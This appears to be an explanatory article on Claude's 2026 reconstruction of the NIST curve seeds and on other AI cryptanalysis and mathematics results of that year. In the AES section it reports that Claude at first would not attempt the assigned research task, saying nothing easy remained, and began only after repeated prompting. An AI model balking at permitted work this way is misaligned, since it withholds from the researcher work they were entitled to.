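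Nobody has found a rule that accounts for the 11 skipped candidates. Valsorda suggests that the program may have drawn on the same generator while testing a curve, used up some of the output, and so never tried the candidates in it. But the gaps this would leave aren't regular. He also suggests a bug that made one of the algorithms return the wrong result half the time. Off-the-shelf software can now do these calculations in minutes, but in 1997 they were at the limit of what anyone could do.

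A bug of that kind fits the numbers quite well. A program that failed at random on half of all usable curves would skip an average of one before each success. In the four runs that produced a single curve, the program skipped none, one, none and three, which is also an average of one, though four runs are too few to settle whether there was such a bug. The bug would also have been hard to notice, because every curve the program accepted was usable.

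The skipped candidates could be a sign that somebody was choosing among the curves. According to Owen, Anthropic says it doesn't know whether the program applied some further criterion or skipped them by accident. Anthropic argues that too few were skipped for a deliberate choice of weak curves to be plausible. If somebody rejected candidate 876 because its curve was sound and accepted candidate 1,842 because its curve was weak, weak curves would have to be so common that one turned up on the second try.

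That argument covers only choices within a run. The NSA could also have started the program at many different times and published the run it liked best.

### The remaining gaps

Anthropic and Valsorda give different accounts of the binary-field curves. Valsorda says in a postscript that the team worked out how the seeds of the NIST B-curves were generated, and he mentions no exception. Owen, following Anthropic's post, says that four of these seeds have been traced and lists one as unexplained. The unexplained seed is the one for B-163, and it lacks the zero top bits that the other four have. Anthropic's count is more specific, and Valsorda was probably rounding up, since he adds that "no one uses those, so who cares".

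He has a point that little depends on B-163. As Bernstein and Lange note, the 2023 version of the Digital Signature Standard describes all elliptic curves over binary fields as deprecated, meaning they are being phased out.

The generator also doesn't explain Solinas's memory of a joking sentence. Valsorda comments that "memory can play tricks on everyone". B-163's seed is the only NIST seed that could still be the hash of a sentence, though there is no particular evidence that it is.

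A larger gap is the four unexplained base points, those of P-224, P-256, P-384 and P-521, which include the ones in widest use. However, the choice of base point makes no difference to how hard it is to find a private key on these curves. Suppose that somebody had a fast way to solve discrete logarithms for one base point, G, and wanted to attack a system that used another, H. The number of points is prime, so every point is a multiple of G. The attacker could use the fast method once to find the h for which H = hG, and once more to find the q for which the victim's public key is qG. The victim's private key would then be

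k = q / h (mod n)

where n is the number of points. A curve is therefore equally weak or equally strong for all base points. This differs from Dual_EC_DRBG, where the backdoor was a secret relation between two published points. The signature standard fixes only one.

### How much choice did the NSA have?

Before October 2026, outsiders had to assume that the NSA could have tried as many seeds as its computers could handle. Koblitz and Menezes's argument from the size of the weak class applied only to a simple search, not to the subtler one that Bernstein and Lange described to them in 2017. According to Valsorda, that subtler search could have used a choice among 2⁷⁰ seeds (70 bits of freedom) to find a curve in a hypothetical class of only 2⁶¹ weak curves.

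There are around 2²⁴⁹ usable curves over a 256-bit field, so 2⁷⁰ tries would almost certainly miss a particular weak curve. The designer would probably look instead for any curve with the same number of points as a weak one, though this is our inference from those two numbers. Two curves with the same number of points over the same field are linked by a map called an isogeny. Someone who can compute this map can transfer a discrete logarithm problem to the weak curve and solve it there.

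There are far fewer possible numbers of points than there are curves. Curves over the field of P-256 can have about 2¹³⁰ different numbers of points, of which about 2¹²² are prime. If 2⁶¹ weak curves all had different prime numbers of points, about one usable curve in 2⁶¹ would be related to a weak one. Only one seed in a few hundred gives a usable curve, so the designer would have to try about 2⁷⁰ seeds to find a usable curve related to a weak one, which agrees with Valsorda's figure.

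Now that the program is known, the designer's freedom can be counted. Valsorda supposes that the NSA could have picked any second of 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 usable candidates after it:

2²⁶ × 2⁴ = 2³⁰

or about a billion curves. Sixteen is generous, because none of the five NIST curves came later than fourth among the usable candidates in its run. With a billion curves to choose from, the 2017 search would have had about one chance in two billion of finding a relative of one of the 2⁶¹ weak curves.

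Valsorda's count assumes that the starting values were times from those two years, but the conclusion holds without that assumption, because a designer would still have had far fewer than 70 bits of freedom. srand48 takes only 32 bits, so a designer who could choose any number would have had 36 bits. The designer could also have changed the program itself, for example by assembling the bytes in a different order, but all ten prime-field seeds come from the same program, so a change made to suit one curve would have changed the others.

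The NSA would also have struggled to use even 30 bits in 1997. To find a billion usable curves, it would have had to count the points on nearly 200 billion curves, when even one count was still difficult. The 70-bit search would have needed about three billion times as many counts, so it was implausible even before anyone knew about the generator.

### What this does for trust in the curves

Valsorda concludes that 30 bits are not enough for any "NOBUS" ("nobody but us") backdoor, a weakness that only its owner can exploit. Cook goes further and writes that the researchers showed the curves "were not seeded with a backdoor". Owen reports Anthropic's own claim that a deliberate backdoor is now much less plausible.

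Anthropic's version is the most accurate of the three, because a billion choices are still enough to find a common weakness. If one usable curve in a million were secretly weak, about a thousand of the billion would be weak, and each would have an ordinary clock reading. The only argument against this possibility is the older one, that outsiders would have noticed such a large class of weak curves.

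Koblitz and Menezes's argument works well against common weaknesses but less well against rare ones, since outsiders could easily overlook 2⁶¹ weak curves among 2²⁴⁹. The clock readings address the rare ones, but neither argument fully rules out weaknesses of intermediate rarity. With 30 bits of freedom, a search for relatives would need about 2⁹² weak curves to have a good chance of success. That is two billion times as many as in the 2017 scenario, but still a tiny share of all curves, and we can't be sure that somebody would have found such a class.

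Bernstein and Lange's standard for curves requires more than a known origin. Their website SafeCurves grades curves on whether they are "rigid", which roughly means that the designer had hardly any choice. It rates a curve called M-221 as fully rigid because its prime is the largest one below 2²²¹ and its main coefficient is as small as possible. Before the discovery, it rated P-224 "manipulatable" because its coefficients came from hashing an unexplained seed. That reason no longer holds, but P-224 still isn't rigid, because a designer who dislikes the result of one clock reading can wait a second and try again.

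Few standards would satisfy such a strict test. In their paper on manipulating standards, Bernstein and colleagues imagine an authority named Jerry who can publish any curve that passes the public's test. They estimate that under criteria like those of Brainpool, a family of curves derived from the digits of well-known mathematical constants, Jerry could target a weakness found in one curve in a million. By Valsorda's deliberately generous count, the NSA had about a thousand times as many options as Jerry would have under those criteria.

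Bernstein and Lange also object to the NIST curves for a reason unrelated to the seeds. In 2019 NIST wrote that it was "not aware of any vulnerabilities to attacks on these curves" when people implement them correctly. They replied in 2024 that the curves are hard to implement correctly. The simplest code for these curves tends to give wrong results for a few rare points, or to leak secret data through its running time. Bernstein and Lange say that attackers exploit such mistakes in practice, and that a better choice of curve would have prevented most of them.

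Valsorda thinks that engineers have since dealt with much of this. In 2015 three researchers published formulas for adding points that work without exceptions. Programmers can now use arithmetic code with a machine-checked proof of correctness. Newer ways of signing also no longer depend entirely on a good random number for each signature, where a bad one could easily reveal the private key. Now that the origin of the seeds has been explained too, he would recommend the NIST curves over Curve25519, although he expects post-quantum signatures to replace them soon.

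## Was the puzzle hard, or had people looked in the wrong place?

Claude's reconstruction of the seeds in half an hour is impressive if the puzzle was hard, but less so if any competent programmer who ignored Solinas's joking sentence could have solved it. Commentators disagree about which is closer to the truth.

Steve Gibson discussed the result on 20 October 2026 on Security Now, a weekly podcast about computer security. TWiT, the podcast's network, summarised the discussion in *How AI Cracked the Mystery of ECDSA Curves* (2026). According to the summary, Gibson thinks a new era has begun in mathematics, science and cryptanalysis (the search for weaknesses in cryptographic methods), because an AI could solve a riddle that human experts had left unsolved for so long. The wording may not be his, because TWiT labels the summary "AI-generated, human-reviewed". TWiT advertised a "jaw-dropping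 breakthrough" on the episode's page, *ECDSA's Curves Origins* (2026).

John Cook was less impressed, writing in a footnote to his October post that the search had taken "a lot of brute force". He allowed that somebody had to be clever to think of possibilities worth checking, but called even that "sorta brute force at a higher level of abstraction". He concluded that the result doesn't make language models a threat to encryption, because looking for weaknesses in ciphers differs from looking for old seeds. By 5 December, Cook was writing about reported attacks on cryptography itself in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* (Cook, 2026), but those are separate work and aren't evidence of how hard this puzzle was.

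Few cryptographers seem to have said in public how hard they thought the puzzle was. In the comments on *Claude выяснил, откуда взялись параметры эллиптических кривых NIST* (2026), a short news item by the user ant1 on the Russian site Linux.org.ru, one reader wrote, roughly, "So you could do it that way?" Another asked whether Claude had guessed that the generator was lrand48 or had found it out. Claude did both, and guessing may have been much harder or much easier than finding out.

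### The case for skill

As far as the published accounts show, nobody told Claude what kind of process to look for. The NSA could have taken its bytes from dice, a noisy circuit or a table in a book, and most such sources leave no pattern to test for. Antipov writes that Claude asked what code from the late 1990s could have left a noticeable mathematical trace in the published values. That was a good starting question because Claude could test possible answers using only those values.

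The trace Claude then found was the zero top bits in four of the binary-curve seeds. These had been visible to anyone for 25 years, but nobody seems to have mentioned them publicly before.

The prizewinning seeds lacked the zeros, and a less persistent investigator might have decided that a different program had made them. Claude still assumed the same generator, but supposed that the program had used fewer bits from each call, and chose a mathematical tool that suited this. It recovered clock readings from the right years without having to assume the years.

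### How much brute force did it take?

Cook's description doesn't fit Owen's account of the method, which is the fullest. In that account, Claude worked backward from the seeds with the LLL algorithm, so it never had to run through the possible clock readings. TWiT describes something closer to brute force, in which Claude simulated the output of old generators from various timestamps until it matched the seeds. Owen follows Anthropic's post more closely and is probably right, though without a transcript outsiders can't tell how much trial and error the half hour involved.

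Brute force would have worked too, and cheaply. The P-192 seed was candidate 139 of its run, so it ends at byte 2,780 of the generator's output. Someone who suspected the right program could have produced the first 2,780 bytes for every second of 1997:

31,536,000 × 2,780 ≈ 88 billion steps

That takes about 15 minutes at a hundred million steps a second, a modest rate for one modern processor core. A home computer from 2000, at a tenth of the speed, would have needed two and a half hours. The passphrase search, estimated at 2⁵⁰ phrases with a thousand counter values each, takes about 13 million times as many steps.

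The searcher would also have had to guess which generator the program used, how many bits it kept from each call and in what order it stored them. But running a search of this size for each of the 34 combinations that Claude reportedly tried would take one core only a little over eight hours.

The lattice method was still the better one, because it doesn't depend on guessing the date. The starting values of the binary-curve seeds look like times in 1984, so a searcher who tried only clock readings from the late 1990s on those seeds would have found nothing, even with the right generator.

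Cook's other claim, that choosing what to try was itself a kind of brute force, is harder to accept. By that standard, a doctor who tests for the four most likely diseases is also using brute force. People usually call a search brute force when it covers so many possibilities that nobody has to judge which are likely. This list had only 34 entries, and most of the skill lay in keeping it short.

His argument about encryption is stronger. lrand48 was never meant to protect secrets, and Claude exploited weaknesses that designers of ciphers take care to avoid. TWiT warns that the same techniques could be used to attack cryptographic systems, which is true of systems that make the same mistake. The Netscape browser made it by seeding its random number generator with the time and two process IDs, and two Berkeley students, Ian Goldberg and David Wagner, broke its encryption in 1995.

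### Was anyone really looking?

Because of the Netscape break, cryptographers also knew to suspect the clock two years before the NSA generated its first curves. By the end of the 1980s, researchers had published lattice attacks on generators that reveal only part of their state. A specialist with the right idea could have solved the puzzle in 2000, as soon as NIST published the curves.

The passphrase story can't explain why nobody tested the seeds for traces of a generator at the time. Solinas told it to Bernstein in September 2014, and it became widely known only with Weis's article in 2023. So outsiders had no false clue to follow for more than half of the 25 years, yet there is no record of anyone running such a test. The most likely reason is that hardly anybody was trying.

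Interest grew after the Dual_EC_DRBG scandal in 2013, but the people who cared most about the curves had little need for an innocent explanation. Critics were working out what a dishonest designer could have done undetected. Koblitz and Menezes defended the curves with arguments that didn't depend on where the seeds came from. Valsorda says the theories about the seeds appealed mostly to "the non-specialist public", a group that included few people able to reverse-engineer a generator.

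Those who did investigate mostly treated the puzzle as a historical question, to be settled from records and people's memories. Anthropic calls Weis's work an "amateur investigation" and describes its own result as "a fun closing chapter" that requires no action from anyone. Cryptographers had better problems to build a career on.

The bounty gave people a modest reason to try. The first person to find a pre-seed would have earned $6,144, about two weeks' pay for a well-paid American engineer. Valsorda also aimed it mainly at password crackers, whose software is good at hashing guesses but useless for recovering a generator's state.

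One participant in the IETF mailing list discussion came close to the right idea without any clue from Solinas. They wrote that they half expected to find that the P-256 seed came from the random number tables in the CRC handbook, a reference book for scientists. This was the right sort of suspicion, that somebody at the NSA had used whatever random numbers were at hand. But the participant only did a web search. Being free of the false story wasn't enough to solve the puzzle, because somebody also had to test the numbers.

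### The misleading witness

The story did real damage after 2014. Solinas had supplied the seeds himself, so he was about as good a witness as an investigator could hope for. The four people who repeated the story to Weis may all have heard it from Solinas, in which case their accounts added no evidence beyond his own.

Solinas's account also gave people a reason not to examine the seeds. The output of a good hash function has no visible pattern, so anyone who believed that the seeds were SHA-1 hashes would have expected to learn nothing from their bits. But the zeros in the binary-curve seeds were evidence against his account.

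The story even shaped what people imagined a solution would be. Security Cryptography Whatever (2023) introduced its episode with Weis by quoting the view that concerns about the seeds would lose all serious support once somebody found "an intelligible English string" that produced them. Sceptics also reasoned within the story's terms. One of Schneier's readers wondered whether the NSA's man had really searched for his sentences or was hiding where the seeds came from, but the actual explanation was an honest mistake.

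Failed searches did little to discredit the story, because people could always blame the wording. Suppose that a searcher was 90% sure of Solinas's account and ran through a list of phrases that had an even chance of including the right one. If nothing matched, the searcher should still have been about 82% sure:

(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1) ≈ 0.82

A searcher who trusted Solinas still had good reason to try a few generators. Even with a 1 in 50 chance of success, the $12,288 prize had an expected value of about $245, enough to pay for an evening's programming and some hours of computer time. It seems more likely that the idea didn't occur to the searchers than that they considered and rejected it.

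Choosing the hypothesis was therefore the only part of the puzzle that was hard in any strong sense, and mainly for people who had heard the story. The calculations were easy for a specialist by the standards of 2000. Much of the delay was due to neglect, especially before 2014. People also expected the NSA to use something more sophisticated than a simple library function, though in hindsight a generator started from the clock looks like an obvious guess, since the seeds never had to be secret and any arbitrary bytes would do.

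The false story wasn't the only obstacle, though. The skipped candidates, the seed of B-163 and four base points are still unexplained, even though the NSA's generator is now known. Some of the explanations may depend on details of the original program that can't be recovered from the published numbers.

### What the request left out

The request left out the passphrase story, so Claude began without the clue that had misled everyone else since 2014. Antipov writes that Claude "went the other way", which suggests that the model considered the story and rejected it. It may have, but it is just as possible that the story never came up in the session.

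The request left out Solinas's email about Bob and Jerry, which makes the comparison with human searchers unfair in Claude's favour. The Anthropic employees who had followed the rumour without success had the same seeds and, presumably, plenty of computing power. If the request had included the email, Claude might have spent its half hour hashing sentences too. Whoever wrote the request deserves some of the credit for the choice of hypothesis if the omission was deliberate.

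Anthropic could measure how much the omission mattered by asking the same model the question many times, with Solinas's email in half of the requests. It could then compare how often the model found the generator with and without the email. It doesn't appear to have published such a comparison. The same test on people is probably no longer possible, because it would need cryptographers who have heard neither the false story nor the answer.

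## How does it compare with AI results in cryptanalysis in 2026?

The generator behind the seeds was easy to attack, but three months earlier another Claude model had made progress against targets that experts had designed to be hard to break. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) describes two attacks found by Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had not released to the general public. One was on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other was on a shortened version of AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, which encrypts much of the world's data.

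In the autumn, people also used AI models to read old coded letters. That work is closer to the search for the seeds than either attack is.

| Case | Model | People's part | Time and cost | How to check it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST curve seeds | Internal research version of Claude | Chose the question and worded the request | Under 30 minutes; no public figure for cost | Regenerate the seeds, which takes seconds | Five seeds traced to a generator and a clock |
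| HAWK | Claude Mythos Preview | One researcher managed the project | About 60 hours; about $100,000 | Run the code on a small version, which takes hours | Designers withdrew the scheme |
| AES-128, 7 of 10 rounds | Claude Mythos Preview | One researcher built the software around the model and sent a few prompts | About a week; about $100,000 | Follow the argument on paper, which took two people nearly a month | Attack 200 to 800 times faster, still impractical |
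| Coded letter of 1809 | GPT-6 Astra | An engineer ran the model | Six hours | See whether the decoded text makes sense | One letter became readable |

### HAWK

HAWK's designers hoped it would withstand quantum computers. They had entered it in a competition NIST opened in 2022 for new signature schemes. It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years, but nobody had deployed it yet.

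HAWK depends on lattices, the regular grids of points that LLL also works on. Roughly, the signer publishes a description of a lattice that is hard to work with and keeps an easier one secret, and a forger would have to recover the secret description from the public one. Researchers had already proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would help a forger who could find it efficiently. They didn't know whether HAWK's lattice had a symmetry of this kind that could be found efficiently, and Claude found one.

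The attack roughly halves the strength of a HAWK key, measured in bits. Cryptographers had expected the smallest version, HAWK-256, to take about 2⁶⁴ steps to break. Claude's attack needs about 2³⁸, or 67 million times fewer. Larger keys are still far too strong to break, and the designers could have restored the lost security by doubling the key size. But HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency, and longer keys would have removed most of its advantage over its rivals. Anthropic had sent the designers the attack in June. The designers withdrew HAWK the day after the announcement, according to the website PostQuantum.com.

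The researcher who ran the project had a background in theoretical computer science but was not a lattice expert. According to Anthropic, the human advice was mostly about how to keep track of ideas and which software to use for checking. Several copies of the model worked in parallel and exchanged messages. One dismissed the key idea too early as infeasible, but another kept working on it and got it to work. The two eventually agreed.

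In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) considers the HAWK result very meaningful because the scheme had a real chance of becoming a standard. He was struck that the attack contains no fundamentally new mathematics and instead extends well-known tools that any specialist could have picked up. He thinks AI is especially good at applying existing methods this thoroughly.

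That description fits the seeds too, since Claude traced them with methods from the 1980s. But HAWK is much better evidence of skill, because specialists had a professional reason to look for a flaw in it and had spent two years doing so, while hardly anyone had worked on the seeds. HAWK also took 60 hours, compared with at most half an hour for the seeds. At the HAWK project's average rate of about $1,700 an hour, half an hour would have cost about $800, and probably less if only one copy of the model was running.

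### Seven rounds of AES

AES encrypts data by repeating an operation called a round. AES-128, the version with a 128-bit key, has ten rounds. Cryptographers regularly attack versions with fewer rounds to gauge the full cipher's safety margin. Claude improved on the best attack of its type against seven rounds.

Attacks of this type save time by looking up intermediate results in a huge stored table. At one stage of the earlier attack, the attacker had to try 256 possibilities and look up each one. Claude found a way to label the table's entries so that the label is the same for all 256, so the attacker no longer has to guess. Computing the labels takes extra work, and Claude found other savings to offset it. Overall, the new attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the earlier one, depending on how one measures running time.

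Nobody could carry out the attack. The attacker would first have to get somebody to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing under the same secret key. Green puts the remaining work at 2⁸⁹ cipher operations, which would take a billion computers, each doing a billion operations a second, about 20 years.

He found this result much less interesting than the one on HAWK and called it a modest improvement on work from 2013. He also doubted whether the speedup was entirely real, because nobody can run the attack and the gain calculated on paper might shrink once somebody worked out every detail.

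At first, Claude wouldn't try, telling the researcher that nothing easy remained to be found in "the most-studied block cipher in existence". The researcher replied that models tend to think the problem is impossible and need a lot of prompting, and Claude then rewrote its own instructions to search for new ideas. Over the next three days, the researcher sent three substantive messages telling Claude to stop looking for simple attacks, not to switch to another cipher, and to aim for something worth publishing. None contained any cryptography. Claude found the main idea three days after the last message and finished the attack a few days later, after producing about a billion tokens (the word fragments that language models write in).

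The people in the AES case helped by persisting, which kept the model from stopping on the grounds that AES has no weaknesses left to find. In the case of the seeds, people may have helped by leaving out the discouraging claim that the seeds were hashes. Neither contribution required expertise in the technique that worked, though it took some judgment to see that it was needed.

### How hard the answers were to check

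Claude found the AES attack in about a week, and two Anthropic researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. They weren't cryptographers and spent several hundred hours learning enough of the subject to follow the argument.

Green thinks that checking results is now the bottleneck. He writes that models are good at producing real results but even better at producing misleading ones that look real. Some attacks are easy to check, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers a key. Others need an expert or a machine-checked proof, and someone still has to make sure that the machine-checked proof proves the right statement.

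The seeds are at the easy end of this range. A wrong answer would have failed at the first byte or two, so Claude could test each idea as it went without asking anyone. HAWK offered nearly the same advantage. This probably helps to explain why both results were so clean, and it makes the seeds a poor guide to how a model performs when it can't detect its own mistakes.

### Results on less-studied ciphers

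After the first two attacks, Anthropic's researchers tried Claude on other ciphers. LEA, the Lightweight Encryption Algorithm, is an international standard for small, low-power devices. It has 24 rounds, and the best published attack on 13 of them needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages. Claude's attack needs fewer than 2³⁰ messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. Claude also found a practical attack on 6 of the 32 rounds of the Serpent cipher, where the published attack needed more than 2⁷⁰ pairs. Neither attack threatens the full cipher, and Anthropic said both results were recent and that it had not yet fully studied them.

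Claude gained less than a factor of ten on three other algorithms. One was SHA-1, the hash function used to generate the NIST curves, and a gain of that size does not bring anyone close to inverting it.

The gain on LEA was much larger than on AES, which has received more scrutiny than almost any other cipher. Anthropic suspects that many ciphers in use have had less attention than they deserve and may have weaknesses that a model could find. The seeds fit this pattern. However, two ciphers are too few to establish a rule, and reviewers had not neglected HAWK.

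### Lattice cryptography

In July, Green saw no sign yet that AI models had the groundbreaking intuition to make real progress against the best symmetric ciphers, in which both sides share a key. He expected more from them in public-key cryptography, which rests on a handful of mathematical problems that too few people have studied. On 30 November, Anthropic published a public-key result about structured lattices, the basis for several of NIST's new post-quantum standards, including ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signatures.

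The result is a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. If an attack takes 2ⁿ steps, where n measures the size of the problem, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises the number of steps from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹². A typical quasi-polynomial formula is n raised to the power log₂ n. Under that formula, the same doubling raises the number of steps only from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹, so longer keys add much less security than designers had expected.

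These figures show only how the work grows. The actual algorithm has enormous overheads, according to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), which was written by outside cryptographers. Anthropic had shown the results to several of the group's members two weeks earlier. Even against the smallest versions of the two standards, the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, which makes it vastly worse than known attacks. The speedup also appears only as n grows, but the standards keep n fixed at 256 and become stronger by adding more components of that size.

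CIRG expects the attack to improve soon and considers the key question to be whether the improvements will reduce the work actually needed to break the standards. It still recommends moving to post-quantum cryptography and advises users to choose the highest security level they can support. In *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, the cryptographer Eli Ben-Sasson (2026) also sees no immediate threat but thinks that nobody should dismiss the result.

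Of the published results, the lattice result is the least similar to the work on the seeds. Claude's answer about the seeds completely settled a historical question without changing anyone's security. The lattice result breaks nothing at present, but it changes what cryptographers believe about a whole family of problems. CIRG also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that use OpenAI's new algorithm for the logic problem 3-SAT.

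### Two RSA numbers

RSA, an older public-key method, is secure only as long as nobody can split a very large number into its two prime factors. In 1991 the company RSA Security published a list of such numbers as a challenge. On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu factored RSA-260, which has 260 decimal digits. The previous record, RSA-250, had stood since February 2020, according to Gudipati's (2026) entry in an online catalogue of primes, *50286...78379 (130-digits)*.

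PostQuantum.com reported that the next record, RSA-896, was factored 16 days later with Claude's help. RSA-896 is named for its length in bits, whereas RSA-260 is named for its length in decimal digits. RSA-260 is 862 bits long, according to Cook's *New RSA number factored*.

It isn't clear whether AI contributed to the first record. Lu has said very little about his method, apart from a remark about "good old paper and pencil" that Scientific American suspects was a joke. The magazine's guess that he tried random primes until one divided the number can't be right, because there are about 3 × 10¹²⁷ primes with 130 digits, too many to search this way.

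Known mathematics is enough to explain both records. The best published method for numbers of this size is the number field sieve, which mathematicians developed around 1990. The team that factored RSA-250 with it used about 2,700 core-years, where a core-year is one processor core running for a year. By the usual formula for the method's running time, RSA-260 takes about 2.6 times as much work, or roughly 7,000 core-years, and RSA-896 about 6.7 times as much, or roughly 18,000. A well-funded team can buy that much computing. If Claude worked within the known method, it contributed engineering, such as adapting the software or organising the calculation, and most of the work was computation on somebody else's hardware.

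The same formula makes RSA-2048, a size in common use, about 35 billion times as hard as RSA-896.

Anyone can check the factorization at once by multiplying the two primes, and the seeds are as quick to check. But factoring is a poor comparison in other ways. Everyone knew what to compute and roughly how much computation it would take, whereas the hard part with the seeds was thinking of the right calculation.

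### Historical ciphers

The seed puzzle is most like coded letters that nobody has been able to read, often for centuries. In both cases, someone used an ordinary method of the time and left no record of the details, so the solver has little to work from except the result and some knowledge of the period.

In October 2026, AFP reported that people using general-purpose AI models had solved dozens of these ciphers since the start of autumn. Carter Church, an engineer, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, told AFP that AI had helped crack most of the ciphers on it since mid-September.

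A correct solution can prove itself without any help from the person who wrote the message. In a simple substitution cipher, which swaps each letter of the alphabet for another, there are 26! possible keys, or about 2⁸⁸. English is predictable enough that each letter of a message rules out wrong keys at a rate of roughly 3.2 bits. So it takes about

88 / 3.2 ≈ 28 letters

before only one key is likely to give readable English. The same reasoning rules out a coincidental match for the seeds.

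Decodings of real letters are often harder to confirm. Many old military and diplomatic ciphers used numbers for whole words as well as letters, and a number that appears only once may fit several words. A decoded letter can therefore be mostly right but include a few guesses, whereas a regenerated seed is wrong unless every bit matches.

Tomokiyo's list is better evidence than the seeds of how widespread this ability is. He chose the ciphers because people had failed to solve them, so nobody can suspect an AI company of picking the ones its model happened to solve. Church's letter also shows that an individual could do this kind of work with a general-purpose model from another company. Reconstructing the seeds may not have required anything specific to Anthropic's internal model, although nobody seems to have published an attempt at the same problem with other models.

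The ciphers also support the view that many of these puzzles had stayed unsolved through neglect. A list that people had failed to clear over years shrank by more than half in about a month, once anyone curious could ask a solver that didn't get tired or bored. But the people who work on old ciphers had been trying, and they had no equivalent of Solinas's story to mislead them all. Their failures suggest that patience and broad knowledge were also scarce.

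### The findings that Anthropic and OpenAI have withheld

Anthropic's July post ended by asking what researchers should do if a model found a flaw in cryptography that people already relied on, and within months the company had to decide. In a warning on 2 December, the NSA cited discoveries reported to the government by AI laboratories that "impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". The quotation comes from a news report, *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (Tangermann, 2026), whose headline is much stronger than the quoted words.

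On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They named no algorithm and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. A week earlier, Cook (2026), in *Cryptography in the Age of AI*, had given a reason to suspect that the laboratories were not hiding such breakthroughs.

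Outsiders can't test these findings as they tested the seeds, so the evidence is indirect. The two companies say they are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. The move is expensive to make just for appearances, so it suggests that the weaknesses are real, but it doesn't show how serious they are. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. He adds that Google has also reported faster progress than expected, though to a lesser extent.

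The government's response has caused a dispute. *The New York Times* reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI some weeks earlier to pause their research on cryptography and leave any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) noted that neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied this at the time. VandeHei also reports a request to pause, and says it is unclear whether all the laboratories complied. The joint statement announces no pause and defends the research, saying that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act.

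According to VandeHei, one reason for a pause is that intelligence officials fear China could steal the work and use it to break encryption.

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, argued against a pause in an essay published the day after the newspaper's report, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026). She supports caution in disclosing discoveries but not slowing discovery itself, and wants AI laboratories, security agencies and cryptographers to coordinate more closely. She thinks nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories, and that confidence in a system comes from its surviving serious attempts to break it. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though cryptographers have made the same argument for decades.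 The joint statement, published the day after her essay, cites it in support.

The value of a pause depends on how soon somebody else would find the same weaknesses. If rivals are years behind, a pause usefully delays a dangerous method, but if they are months behind, it mainly deprives defenders of a warning. The statement that two companies found weaknesses separately, within months of each other, favours Goldwasser's position, although both are American laboratories with models of similar strength.

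In its assessment of the lattice results, CIRG also asks the laboratories to share what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. Reports of failed attacks would help cryptographers decide which systems to trust, and they reveal far less to an adversary than reports of successful ones.

On 7 December *The New York Times* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that one of the withheld findings concerns elliptic-curve cryptography. According to TMTPost's summary, *Anthropic和OpenAI被曝发现椭圆曲线密码学漏洞*, Anthropic found the weakness in October and OpenAI largely reproduced it in November. When asked about this, the companies only pointed to their joint statement. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Identified, OpenAI Reproduced Elliptic-Curve Weakness* (2026) cautions that the report doesn't establish a breach of Bitcoin or of bank transactions.

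If the report is right, AI has found a flaw in one of the most closely studied parts of cryptography, so a lack of attention could hardly explain why it wasn't found earlier. Anthropic also published the origin of the NIST seeds in October, but no public information links the two findings.

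## How does it compare with AI results in mathematics in 2026?

On 16 October 2026, the day after Anthropic's team claimed the bounty for the seeds, an internal Claude research model found an algorithm that disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which much of theoretical computer science had relied on. OpenAI announced its own disproof ten days later. The seed puzzle was a small problem by comparison. It was also a different kind of problem, because solving it meant finding out what one program had done in 1997 and 1998 rather than proving a statement for every possible case.

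### A claim about every algorithm

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. The task is to decide whether n variables can each be set to true or false so that every condition in a list is met. A condition might be "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". With 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to set them, about 10³⁰, which is too many to try.

Researchers had found much better methods than trying them all. As of August 2026 the record was about 1.307ⁿ steps, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, a page in an online list of open problems. For 100 variables that is roughly 400 billion steps, ignoring smaller factors. But each extra variable still multiplied the work by a fixed number, 1.307 instead of 2. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that this kind of growth is unavoidable. Under their hypothesis, there is a fixed number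 c greater than 1 such that every 3-SAT algorithm's running time grows at least as fast as cⁿ.

OpenAI's algorithm grows more slowly than that. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives its running time in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Apart from smaller factors, it is at most

2^(C · n · log log n / √(log n))

where C is a constant. The exponent grows more slowly than n, so the factor that each extra variable adds gets closer and closer to 1 as the formula gets longer. A stronger version of the hypothesis, known as SETH, falls with the original.

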